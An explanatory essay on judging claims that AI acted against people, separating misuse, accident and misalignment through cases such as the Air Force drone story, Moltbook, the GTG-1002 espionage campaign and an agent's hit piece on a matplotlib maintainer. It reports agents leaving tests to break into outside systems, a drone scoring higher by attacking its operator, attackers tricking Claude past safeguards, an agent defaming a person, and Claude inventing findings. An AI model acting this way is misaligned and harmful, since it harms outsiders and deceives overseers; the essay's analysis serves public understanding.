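# Misuse, accident or misalignment: how to judge claims that AI has acted against people

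## The three categories and how their definitions differ

The sentence "an AI attacked a company" can be true in three different situations. In the first, a thief tells an AI agent to break into the company's network, and the agent does it. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line.) In the second, a retailer sets an agent to watch other firms' prices but configures it badly. Nobody intends any harm, but the agent sends the company's servers so many queries that customers cannot get through. In the third, a developer tests an agent's hacking skill with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The agent reaches the real internet, finds a company whose systems look useful for the task, and breaks in, although its instructions ruled that out and nobody directed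 it there.

People who study AI risk usually call these misuse, accident and misalignment. None of them is far-fetched. By the end of 2025, criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 contributing experts. The price-watching agent is an invented example, adapted from *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), but it is a mundane one. Real agents have also left their tests. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) studies incidents from May to September 2026 in which agents under training or evaluation at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced models) reached systems belonging to outsiders.

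The remedy depends on what caused the break-in. If a thief used the model to do it, the matter is one for the police and whoever controls access to the model. If a bad configuration caused it, the remedy is ordinary engineering. If the agent broke in unasked, that raises doubts about how its developer trained and contained it, and about whether the next model will do the same. Writers on the subject use "misuse", "accident" and "misalignment" differently, however, and some use only two of the terms.

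### Who wanted the harm

In *Misalignment and misuse* (2020), the researcher Katja Grace gives the shortest definitions, which classify a bad outcome by who wanted it. The outcome is misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it and its human creators did not, and an accident if those in power did not want it but it happened anyway through error.

The thief and the retailer are easy to place on this test. The agent in the hacking exercise is harder, because what it was after was the hidden data, and the damage to the company came along the way. Taken strictly, nobody wanted the damage at all, the agent included, and the break-in starts to look like an accident. But the same strictness would acquit the thief, who wants money and has no particular wish to see the company suffer. So "wanted" has to cover the means somebody chose as well as the end. With that repair,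 Grace's scheme gives definitions that work for single incidents:

- **Misuse** is harm that a person wanted and used an AI system to bring about.
- **Accident** is harm that no person wanted and that came from an error, whether the system's or its operators'.
- **Misalignment** is a system pursuing aims, or using means, contrary to what its developers intended. It is autonomous when no person directed the harmful act.

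The scope of a task is the set of systems, accounts and people that the task allows an agent to act on. An unsanctioned action is one outside what the agent was permitted to do, whatever its cause. This is the safest term for a break-in until somebody has established why it happened.

Misuse does not require a misaligned system, since a thief would want a perfectly obedient agent. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that future systems of general intelligence would be catastrophically dangerous if misaligned, but also that many current techniques for aligning models plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Developers therefore add safeguards, meaning filters and monitors around a model that block harmful use. They often switch these off when testing what a model can do, so the results may describe a system that no customer can access.

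### What the system knew

Google DeepMind's researchers put a different condition at the centre. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, divide risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
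- **Mistakes:** the system causes harm through a short sequence of outputs without knowing that they would lead to consequences the developer did not intend. Their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's controls would not have prevented it.

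They chose these areas because each calls for its own kind of defence, and they warn that the areas overlap and leave gaps.

The classification then depends on what it means for a system to know something, which the paper defines broadly. A system "knows" a reason for its harmful output if the reason lies in the system or its training, so that the system could in principle predict it. Shah and colleagues call this an intrinsic reason, and the model need not be able to put it into words. An extrinsic reason lies in surroundings that nobody described to the system. For example, if an assistant tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told the assistant about the funeral, the joke is a mistake.

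This breadth leads to some odd examples of misalignment. The paper includes a lending system that disproportionately rejects minority applicants because part of the model responds to their protected status, and a chatbot that praises an argument because the user likes it. Most people would call the lending system faulty or unjust, and would be puzzled to hear that it had knowingly acted against its makers. Under Grace's test it would probably be an accident, since it is hard to find any person or machine that wanted the outcome.

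Other cases count as misuse under Grace's definition but not under that of Shah and colleagues. Suppose a government builds its own model to attack foreign companies. Grace would call this misuse because the people involved want the harm. Shah and colleagues define misuse as going against the developer's intent, and here the developer intends the attack, so the case doesn't meet their definition as written.

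Errors by operators also fit poorly into the four areas, because the paper defines a mistake by what the AI system failed to know. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, for example, the error was made by its engineers. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) recounts that investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. The engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors.

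A broad sense of "know" does little harm when planning defences, but it is misleading when judging a news story, because almost any learned bias would count as a system knowingly acting against its makers. A better test is whether the system had reason to know that it was exceeding its limits. An investigator can look for evidence of this in the instructions the agent received and in what it encountered during the task. The obvious place to start is the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before acting, though this text may not reflect the model's actual reasons.

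### One event under several schemes

Bengio and colleagues group risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread deployment across society. A malfunction is any failure of a system to operate as its developer or user intended. Malfunctions include a chatbot inventing facts and "loss of control", a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The survey lists misalignment as something that makes loss of control more likely. Its glossary defines misalignment as a propensity to act in conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and does not require the system to know about the conflict. Because a system can have a propensity without acting on it, a model can be misaligned in this sense for years before it harms anybody.

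Before these schemes, the usual division was between misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe described it as the prevailing approach in 2019, with accidents covering harm from AI systems "behaving in unintended ways". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential research agenda, had already defined accidents to include harmful behaviour that emerges when designers give a system the wrong objective. Most of what people now call misalignment fits that description.

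So two people can agree on every fact of the hacking exercise and still seem to contradict each other, without noticing that they are using "accident" in different senses. One says, "It was an accident, nobody wanted it." The other answers, "It was no accident, the agent was misaligned." The first person is using the word as the older scheme does, to rule out misuse and nothing more. The second takes it to mean that the agent merely made a mistake, and denies that.

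A forum post titled *Proposal* contains a dialogue in which Alice hears that Bob worries about AI destroying humanity and assumes he means misuse. He says that the AI does it on its own. She asks whether there is anything else like that, he mentions nuclear explosions, and she concludes that he means misuse after all. The post proposes calling the danger from unaligned AI an accident risk, in the sense of an industrial accident with heavy machinery, partly because the phrase discourages people from reading human desires into a machine. One commenter objects that "accident" leaves out the frightening part, the agency of the opponent, and that the right comparison is war. The word correctly implies that the developers did not want the harm, but it is misleading about how the system behaves once it is running.

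OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* broadens the terms in a different way. It defines misuse as people applying AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values, and misalignment as any behaviour out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. Its examples of misalignment include actions on a user's behalf that have unintended bad consequences, so the category covers much that others would call error.

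Applied to the three histories, the definitions give these results:

| Scheme | Thief directs the agent | Retailer's agent floods the servers | Agent leaves its test and breaks in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | misuse | accident | accident |
| Grace | misuse | accident | misalignment, if "wanted" covers means |
| Shah and colleagues | misuse | mistake, if the agent did not know | misalignment, if the agent knew |
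| Bengio and colleagues | malicious use | malfunction | malfunction |
| OpenAI | misuse | misalignment | misalignment |

The schemes agree about the thief and part company over the other two.

Technical papers on agents use these terms in other senses. In *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), "capability misuse" is something an agent does, and it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. An example is an agent that deletes the production database while trying to free storage space, as it was assigned to do. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) counts an agent as "misaligned" when it obeys malicious instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page. By the definitions above this is misuse, because the attacker wanted the harm and used the agent to cause it. The same paper also counts plain reasoning failures as misaligned actions. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026),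 which classifies reported incidents, codes any use outside the provider's intended purpose as misuse, so a person who meant no harm can be a misuser. Readers who see "misuse" or "misaligned" in a headline about such a paper need to check the paper's definition to know what the word means.

Some people hear an excuse in the word "accident". Commenting on *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post by the AI researcher David Krueger (2023), the researcher Steven Byrnes replied that people get blamed for accidents all the time. He cited the presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had the word in its title and assigned plenty of blame. Byrnes seems right. Calling the Uber crash an accident means that nobody wanted the death, but it leaves open how careless the engineers were.

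### Wanting and knowing without consciousness

"Wanted" and "knows" can describe what a system does, even though they sound like claims about an inner life. Some readers will reject any sentence that applies them to software, and others will read it as an admission that the machine has a mind, but neither reaction is necessary.

To say that an AI agent "wants" an outcome is to say that it keeps steering towards that outcome when circumstances change. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, nobody could have told whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the location, because both produced the same movements. Moving the coin showed that it was pursuing the location. Researchers can check this without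 taking a view on whether the agent feels anything.

Knowing is defined similarly. For Shah and colleagues, a model "knows" a factor if, for instance, researchers could train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, to predict that factor. They compare this to a person's unconscious biases, which affect what the person does even though the person may be unable to report them. The narrower condition, having reason to know, requires even less. An agent meets it if its instructions forbid touching outside systems and it touches one it has already identified as outside, because it had the information and acted against it. Bengio and colleagues state that their definitions of capabilities relevant to loss of control, including deception, are based on observable outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about consciousness or subjective experience.

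Lemieux and Abouzeid, who approach the 2026 incidents from criminology, prefer to call the agents deviant rather than criminal, because the agents broke rules and constraints without the intent that criminal vocabulary assumes. One can still say that an agent "wanted" the hidden data if the word only describes its behaviour. A headline that changes "the agent pursued its task by forbidden means" to "the agent turned on its makers" adds a motive. Sceptics make the opposite error when they dismiss an incident on the grounds that software cannot want anything, because the company's systems were still broken into.

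### The questions to put to a claim

Grace herself doubted that the three terms help much with concrete scenarios, and Krueger objected to dividing cases into accident and misuse at all. Their doubts matter most when an event has several causes. For a first pass, the definitions can be restated as five questions, best asked in this order.

1. **Did the event happen, and did an AI system do it?** Some stories describe a thought experiment or a simulation, and in others a person did the work and the AI's part was small.
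2. **Did a person want the harm?** If so, there was misuse, however much of the labour the agent performed. To leave the person out makes the machine seem more independent than it was.
3. **Was it an error?** The error may be the system's, as with a misread situation, or the operators', as with a brake that engineers had switched off. To miss it makes a blunder sound like hostility.
4. **Did the system have reason to know that it was exceeding its limits?** This separates an agent that wrongly took a real company for part of the exercise from one that had the evidence in front of it and carried on. To skip the question plays the second kind down as a mere glitch.
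5. **How many such cases are there?** One well-documented break-in proves that such a thing can happen and says little about how often. Counts depend on who reports incidents and on the coding scheme, the MIT causal taxonomy being one of several in use.

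## Checking that the event happened and that an AI did it

Most people encounter a claim about a hostile AI third-hand, for example in a screenshot of an article about something somebody said. The first step in checking it is to follow the links and quotations back to the earliest source, either a witness or a document made at the time. The second is to establish whether that source describes a real event, a simulation or something imagined. The last is to look for evidence that an AI system, not a person, produced the act. This step is easy to skip because a bot's name on a user account seems to settle the matter.

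### The Air Force drone

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about a drone at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on combat aircraft, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. The earliest written account is a passage in the Society's report, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit* (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023). The software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the passage on 1 June. It describes a "simulated test" in which a drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final go or no-go. In this account, training had reinforced destroying the sites, so the drone came to treat a no-go as interference and attacked the operator.

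Hamilton told the story as something his own side had done, saying "We were training it in simulation". He said the drone got points for destroying missile sites, and "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective." Jalopnik's *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator* quotes him as adding that the trainers began deducting points for killing the operator, and the drone then destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to restrain it.

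Vice News ran the story on the evening of Thursday 1 June as "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test". According to Channel 4, the article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, and Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines. All three kept some form of the word "simulation", but later retellings sometimes dropped it. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reproduces a tweet, shared hundreds of times, that mentioned a simulation only in its attached screenshot. The tweet's text said that the Air Force trained a drone and that the AI started attacking its operators.

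Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek told Full Fact that the department had conducted no such simulations and that the story was a thought experiment. By Friday Hamilton had told the Society that he "mis-spoke" and that the thought experiment came from outside the military, but Full Fact could not find its source.

A denial from the organisation under suspicion is weak evidence by itself, and neither Full Fact nor Channel 4 could inspect every simulation the US military has run. Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn’t* raised the possibility of a cover-up but acknowledged that there was no evidence for one. The story fails because Hamilton was its only source. Vice, Insider and Fox all relied on his account, so their reports lost their only support when he withdrew it.

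### What the correction leaves standing

Hamilton took back his claim that the simulation had happened, but he maintained that it could happen and called it "a plausible outcome". He based this second claim on an argument about scoring.

Suppose a drone earns one point for each missile site it destroys and nothing for obeying orders. There are ten sites, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. An obedient drone scores seven. A drone that starts by killing the operator receives no more vetoes and scores ten. The designers notice this and deduct five points for killing the operator, which lowers that strategy's score to five, below obedience. But destroying the communication tower also stops the vetoes and carries no penalty, so that strategy scores ten. A training process that favours high scores will push the drone towards destroying the tower, even if the drone has no hostility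 towards anyone. The designers cared about the operator's authority but left it out of the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* counted this sort of wrong objective as a source of accidents.

The argument depends on details that the anecdote does not spell out. If the drone's weapon stays locked until a human says "go", killing the operator leaves the drone with no points. The story therefore works only if the drone treats silence as permission. The simulation must also allow the drone to hit the operator and the tower, and the training run must be long enough, or the system clever enough, for the drone to discover that strategy. Designers could avoid the problem by locking the weapon or by awarding enough points for respecting a veto.

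The thought experiment shows that, with a badly specified reward, a system can score higher by attacking its operator. It doesn't show how likely a real team is to build such a system, or how often the system would find that strategy. Estimating those requires actual experiments, such as the later laboratory tests in which models resorted to blackmail. Citing the drone story as a real incident is an exaggeration. It is also a mistake to cite Hamilton's retraction as proof that the underlying worry was science fiction, because he retracted the claim that the event happened, and the argument about scoring never depended on that claim.

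### Who was writing on Moltbook

On 28 January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, a discussion forum modelled on Reddit where only AI agents are supposed to post while humans watch. Most of the early agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that gives an agent access to its owner's files and messaging apps. Within days, posts appeared about machine consciousness, a lobster-themed religion, secret languages and the overthrow of humanity. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. Fortune's site ran an Associated Press report, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), with a headline saying that agents "plot to overthrow humans". A section further down was headed "Skynet is not here, experts say".

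Unlike the drone's attack, the posts existed and anybody could read them, but it was unclear who had written them. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, told Huamani that the content was probably a mixture of human writing, AI writing, and AI writing on topics a human had picked. Only a post that an agent wrote without being steered to the topic could be evidence of machine plotting, and a reader can't tell from a screenshot whether a post was written that way.

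*Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, reports that Moltbook had no way to verify that an "agent" was an AI and not a person with a script. Engadget's *What the hell is Moltbook, the social network for AI agents?* (2026) mentions a Wired reporter who found it fairly easy to pose as a bot with ChatGPT's help. Wiz also found that a misconfigured database let outsiders read the site's data and edit any post, which it confirmed by changing a live one. Moltbook's team closed the last of these holes on 1 February, so a screenshot from before then may show words that neither the agent nor its owner wrote.

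Wiz also found about 17,000 human owners in Moltbook's database, an average of one for every 88 of the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed. That average may mean very little, because Gal Nagli of Wiz told the Associated Press that he had directed his own agent to register a million users. If the total included those, he was responsible for most of it.

The figure of 17,000 owners, now the standard debunking of Moltbook, shows that the crowd was much smaller than advertised. It doesn't establish who wrote the posts, because an agent can post without consulting its owner. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", which is a reasonable guess about authorship, but a list of owners can't confirm it.

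The evidence is better for some individual posts. Karpathy had shared screenshots of one that called for private spaces where humans could not watch the bots talk. Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review found it was written by a person pretending to be a bot. In *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, Field (2026) reports for The Verge that Stewart looked into other viral posts. Two prominent ones about how AIs might communicate in secret came from agents whose owners were marketing AI messaging apps. This connects the posts to people with a motive, but it doesn't prove that the owners dictated the words. Field also describes how the hacker Jamieson O'Reilly obtained a verified Moltbook account in the name of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, so even a post under a famous bot's name might not have come from that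 bot.

Some of the debunking was also careless. Business Today reported that humans had written "the most dramatic posts on the platform", but the finding it quotes as support is only about the one post that Karpathy shared. It also repeats, without evidence of its own, a software executive's statement that humans had generated the posts about taking over humanity. A correction should get the same checks as the original claim, including a search for its earliest source.

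### The posts nobody has traced

These investigations don't cover most of Moltbook's posts. In *On Moltbook*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's judgement that even the bot-written posts were "more puppetry than autonomy", and a developer's remark that nothing happened there "without explicit human direction". The remark is true but not very informative if it means only that a person set up each agent and gave it a personality. It is wrong if it means that a person ordered each post, because OpenClaw agents run on a schedule, check the site and can post without being told to.

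Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to use that schedule to separate the two. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, unlike one that a person keeps prompting. Li took the gaps between each account's posts and divided their standard deviation by their mean. An account that posts about every four hours, with a standard deviation of one hour, scores 0.25. Li labelled accounts below 0.5 autonomous and accounts above 1.0 human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also looked for the first account to post on each of six viral themes, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous.

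The evidence about who drove the anti-human posts is less clear than Li's summary, which calls the viral narratives "overwhelmingly human-driven". The first account to post such material scored 0.881, in the ambiguous middle range. Li attributes the theme to humans mainly because it shrank from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after a 44-hour shutdown, when owners had to reconnect their agents. But owners also had to reconnect agents that posted entirely by themselves, and the theme may have just gone out of fashion. Posts using the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to the site's own prompts, also fell nearly fourfold over the same period.

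A more serious problem is that Li gives conflicting accounts of the shutdown, which is the main evidence that the timing method works. Li argues in one place that human-influenced accounts came back first, but elsewhere explains a surge of autonomous accounts by saying that they resumed before the human operators did. Li also had no posts of known authorship to test the method on, and 82% of authors had posted too rarely to classify. The safest reading is that nobody has yet traced a viral Moltbook theme to an agent that was clearly acting alone.

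*Mind Viruses* (2026) looked for messages that spread from one agent to the next. Its researchers searched posts up to mid-March for phrases such as demands to repost or to ignore previous instructions, and found about 2,000 posts by some 400 authors. In several clusters that looked like contagion, one or a few agents had written nearly all the posts, and the messages stopped when those agents did. This counts against the idea of a movement among the bots, though a keyword search would miss subtler kinds of spread and the researchers themselves call the analysis rough.

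Later studies have not settled whether people or AI wrote the posts. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account with 6,384 posts in 15 days, probably too many for a person to have typed. That volume suggests some kind of automation, but it does not show that a language model chose the words. The researchers say they did not verify that the accounts were non-human. O'Reilly told Field that authorship was "close to impossible to measure", because posts arrive through a software interface that does not show what generated them.

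If the missing evidence survives, it is in the owners' records of the instructions each agent received and what it did next. Proof that an agent wrote a post would not show what its owner had asked for. The same problem arises with the agent that attacked a software maintainer's reputation.

Even if an agent did write, unprompted, about overthrowing humans, the post would be weak evidence of a plan unless the agent also did something to carry it out. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told Huamani that such a post would not surprise him. Models have trained on Reddit threads and science fiction about AI, so an agent told to post on a forum for AIs will produce something like a Reddit comment full of robot clichés. Stewart, who thinks scheming by AI systems is a real concern, told Field that Moltbook was "just not a very clean experiment" for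 observing it.

### Signs of a weak claim

Four features should lower a reader's confidence in a story of this kind. They don't show that it is false, since the first report of a real incident may have one source and few details. But the story is unconfirmed until more evidence comes out, and anyone repeating it should say so.

- Nobody names the system. Gizmodo noticed at the time that Hamilton's story left unclear what the AI program was, what kind of simulation it ran in and whether it belonged to a government programme. Without a name there is nothing for an outsider to look up or test.
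- There are no logs. For an agent, the useful ones are its instructions and a transcript of its actions. A screenshot of the output, which is all that most people saw of Moltbook, leaves out both. Developers sometimes have good reasons to keep logs private, and then it matters whether anyone independent has read them.
- Everything goes back to a single speaker. Count the people who saw the event or examined the evidence, and ignore the number of outlets that repeated them. It also helps to know whether the speaker has something to sell, as the owners with messaging apps did.
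- Somebody has turned a simulation into an event. Look in the earliest account for words such as "simulated", "scenario" or "hypothetical", and see whether they are still there in the version going round. With the drone this would have caught the tweet but not the talk itself, because Hamilton had already presented a thought experiment as a simulation.

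## Deciding whether a person wanted the harm

An AI system can carry out a real attack in which a person wanted everything it did. To find out whether that happened, an investigator has to look for the person's decisions. Four questions turn up most of them:

1. Who chose the goal? An order to steal a ministry's files differs from an order to fix bugs in scientific software, even if both end in harm to a stranger.
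2. Who chose the victim? A person can name one, or can write a rule that will pick one out later, such as an instruction to retaliate against anybody who rejects the agent's work.
3. Who approved the critical steps? These are the steps that are hard to take back, such as breaking in, copying data or publishing an accusation.
4. Was the harm that person's aim or a side effect? Chosen means count as part of the aim, so a spy who only wants the files has still chosen the break-in.

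The judgement depends on whether the person intended the harm. Investigators have to infer this from the goal the person gave the agent, who was harmed, and what the person approved. Approval alone is weak evidence, because an operator may click "yes" to a harmful step that the agent has described as routine.

None of the questions is about how much of the work the AI did, because misuse depends on what a person decided, and deciding takes very little work. If someone hires a crew to knock down a neighbour's wall, the crew does all the labour, but nobody concludes that the crew had a grudge against the neighbour. The AI's share of the work also rises as agents improve. An attacker who once typed for a week may soon need only one sentence to pursue the same aim. If we judged by share of work, we would end up treating every well-automated crime as the AI's own idea. Conversely, a person might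 do most of a job while the agent, unasked, does the part that hurts somebody.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a spying operation that was using its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

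People made the decisions that matter for the test. Human operators began each campaign by entering a target. They wanted intelligence and chose to get it by breaking in. Claude scouted the targets, looked for weaknesses and sorted the stolen data by value, but people approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go further in, and the final selection of data to take. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Claude did make some choices that a human hacker would once have made, such as which databases inside a network were worth opening, but people had already set the goal and picked the victims.

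The operators also had to deceive the model. They claimed to work for legitimate security firms, told Claude that it was helping with defensive testing, and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless individually. If Claude had already intended to attack these organisations, the operators would not have needed to trick it. Their deception does show a weakness in the safeguards, since the operation ran for some time before its persistence led to its detection.

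The most widely repeated figure, that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, is less solid than it looks. In the full report, it is a share of "tactical work", with people contributing an estimated 10 to 20% of total effort. In the announcement, it is a share of "the campaign", which would also include choosing the targets and building the attack software. Anthropic says it inferred the share from the operation's tempo, the number of requests and the pattern of activity, but does not say what it counted as a unit of work. The share depends heavily on that unit. In one of the report's worked examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People gave all the approvals listed in these examples but, if short reviews went with short runs, supplied only 3 to 5% of the time.

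Outsiders cannot check the figures or the attribution to China, because Anthropic's report names no victims and includes no transcripts or technical traces that other defenders could compare with their own logs. Anthropic could see only what passed through Claude, so its count would miss any planning or hacking the operators did elsewhere and overstate the AI's share. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming passwords that did not work, and Anthropic says the attackers had to validate all its results carefully. That checking is also human work, and it is hard to fit into reviews lasting a few minutes. A day after publication, Anthropic also corrected an error about speed in its announcement, changing "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second.

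These doubts are about how capable the agent was, so they matter for judging how close criminals are to fully automated hacking. They don't affect whether this was misuse, because the operators picked the organisations and wanted them robbed, whether Claude did 50% of the work or 99%.

### How "orchestrated" came to sound like "initiated"

Some of the confusion about GTG-1002 comes from the word "orchestrated" in Anthropic's title. Programmers use it for splitting a job into tasks and running them in the right order, while in ordinary English the person who orchestrates a campaign is its mastermind. Anthropic uses it in the programmers' sense, but is inconsistent about what does the orchestrating. One passage describes Claude as the orchestration system, handing out tasks to copies of itself. In another, the attackers' own software has an "orchestration engine" that hands tasks to Claude.

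The day after the announcement, Underhill (2025) opened *Inside the First AI-Driven Cyber Espionage Campaign* by describing an operation "orchestrated primarily by autonomous AI agents". His next sentence attributes the operation to the Chinese group, but people repeat first sentences, and this one, read alone, suggests that AI agents started spying on their own. A SecureWorld headline from the same day, "China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign" (*Anthropic*, 2025), keeps the degree of automation, which was the news, and makes the hackers the subject of the sentence.

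Calling a directed attack a machine revolt exaggerates what the AI did and obscures the attackers' role. It also leads to the wrong remedy. Anthropic responded by banning the accounts, notifying the targets and the authorities, and improving its detection of similar activity. Those measures make sense when spies are using a model, but they would be a strange way to deal with a model that had started choosing victims for itself.

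### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

GTG-1002 is easy to judge because the people in charge chose the victims. A harder case came in February 2026, when the person in charge had asked for something harmless.

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. On 10 February an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to the library's code, and Shambaugh turned it down, about forty minutes later according to Malik in *When AI Fights Back*. Willison (2026) noted that the account appeared to belong to an agent running on OpenClaw, the program behind most of the early agents on Moltbook. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post as saying that he had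 "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors", and reports that it accused him of gatekeeping.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of four posts, Shambaugh gives a different reason for the rejection. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in any new code contribution, and he had written up this task for beginners to learn from. He describes the agent's post as a defamatory rant of about 1,100 words, meant to shame him into accepting the code. The post drew on research into his background and included invented details. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

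Shambaugh first had to show that an AI agent was involved at all. Using public data from the code-sharing site GitHub, he found that the account had been active day and night for 59 hours without a real break, which hardly any human does, and that the attack appeared eight hours in. The writing style also suggests an agent, because the account's posts use straight apostrophes, while a later statement by its operator uses curly ones, has spelling mistakes and rambles more. Shambaugh eventually put the chance that a human had been posing as an AI at 5%.

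A running agent can still be following a person's instructions. Someone could have typed "write something nasty about him" at any moment in those 59 hours, and the activity chart would look the same. Shambaugh acknowledged in the same post that he could not tell whether the operator had directed the attack.

### What the operator said

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator says the agent's job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them and submit the fixes. The agent was also supposed to keep a blog about its work, set its own reminders and answer comments. The operator's messages to it were mostly five to ten words long, like "respond how you want" and "you respond, dont ask me".

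The operator denies having ordered the attack or read it before it was posted, and claims to have said only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported that people were angry. Between two clauses that begin "I did not", the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The most likely explanation by far is a missing "not", since the rest of the statement makes no sense otherwise. But the statement is unverified and comes from an unnamed person with a reason to play down their part.

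The operator also published the agent's "soul" file, a page of plain English that sets an OpenClaw agent's personality. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, to push back when necessary, and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. Under the heading "The Only Real Rule", it says "Don't be an asshole", forbids leaking private material, and adds that everything else is fair game. The file contains no order to attack anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards.

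The agent could edit this file itself. The operator claims not to know when the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" appeared. Some lines look human-written, such as the one that begins "Your a scientific programming God!", and others read like AI prose. Shambaugh thinks the operator most likely wrote several lines, the agent added others, and the attack followed without anybody asking for it. He puts the probability that the agent acted without direction at 75%, and the probability that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%.

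Shambaugh's estimate of 75% may be a little high. Much of the evidence he lists for it, such as the speed, the style and the round-the-clock activity, helps show that the attacker was an agent and not a human impostor, but does little to show whether a person directed it. On that question he has the operator's denial, a muddled comment in which the agent said its operator's guidance came after the incident, and some facts about motive. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be mild behaviour for a troll, and there was little reason to expect the post to become famous. Somebody did launch a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story spread, but Shambaugh suspects that opportunists were responsible. On balance, the evidence suggests that nobody ordered the attack, but considerable doubt remains.

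Many people read a stronger claim than that. Malik writes that "No human told it to do this", and The Decoder reported early on, before anyone had heard from the operator, that the agent had researched and attacked Shambaugh independently. Both may be right, but Malik's sentence is a claim about the operator's messages to the agent, which no outsider had seen.

### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, writing for the Internet Governance Project before the operator's statement, thought the press had misunderstood the case. He was responding to a Wall Street Journal article that said an AI had "bullied" a Denver engineer, and he thought the article was part of a public relations campaign by Anthropic. In his view, evidence of machine autonomy disappears once people learn what the system was told to do. He made the same complaint about laboratory tests in general, and wondered whether this case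 was also a test, with a simulated software project and Shambaugh as a participant.

He guessed wrong on that last point. The project was real, the account was public, and nothing in the operator's statement suggests a laboratory. His questions about instructions were much better. He asked whether a human had set up the accounts, whether anyone had told the agent to write blog posts and what to put in them, and whether anyone had told it to react angrily to rejection.

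The operator answered most of these questions in a statement, and the answers make the agent look less independent. A person had told it to seek out projects, blog about its work and reply to people without asking first. Anyone who knew only that an AI had "decided" to start a blog and argue with strangers would have been badly misled. But the published instructions don't include an order to attack Shambaugh or whoever rejected the code. If the operator is telling the truth, the agent still acted with some autonomy.

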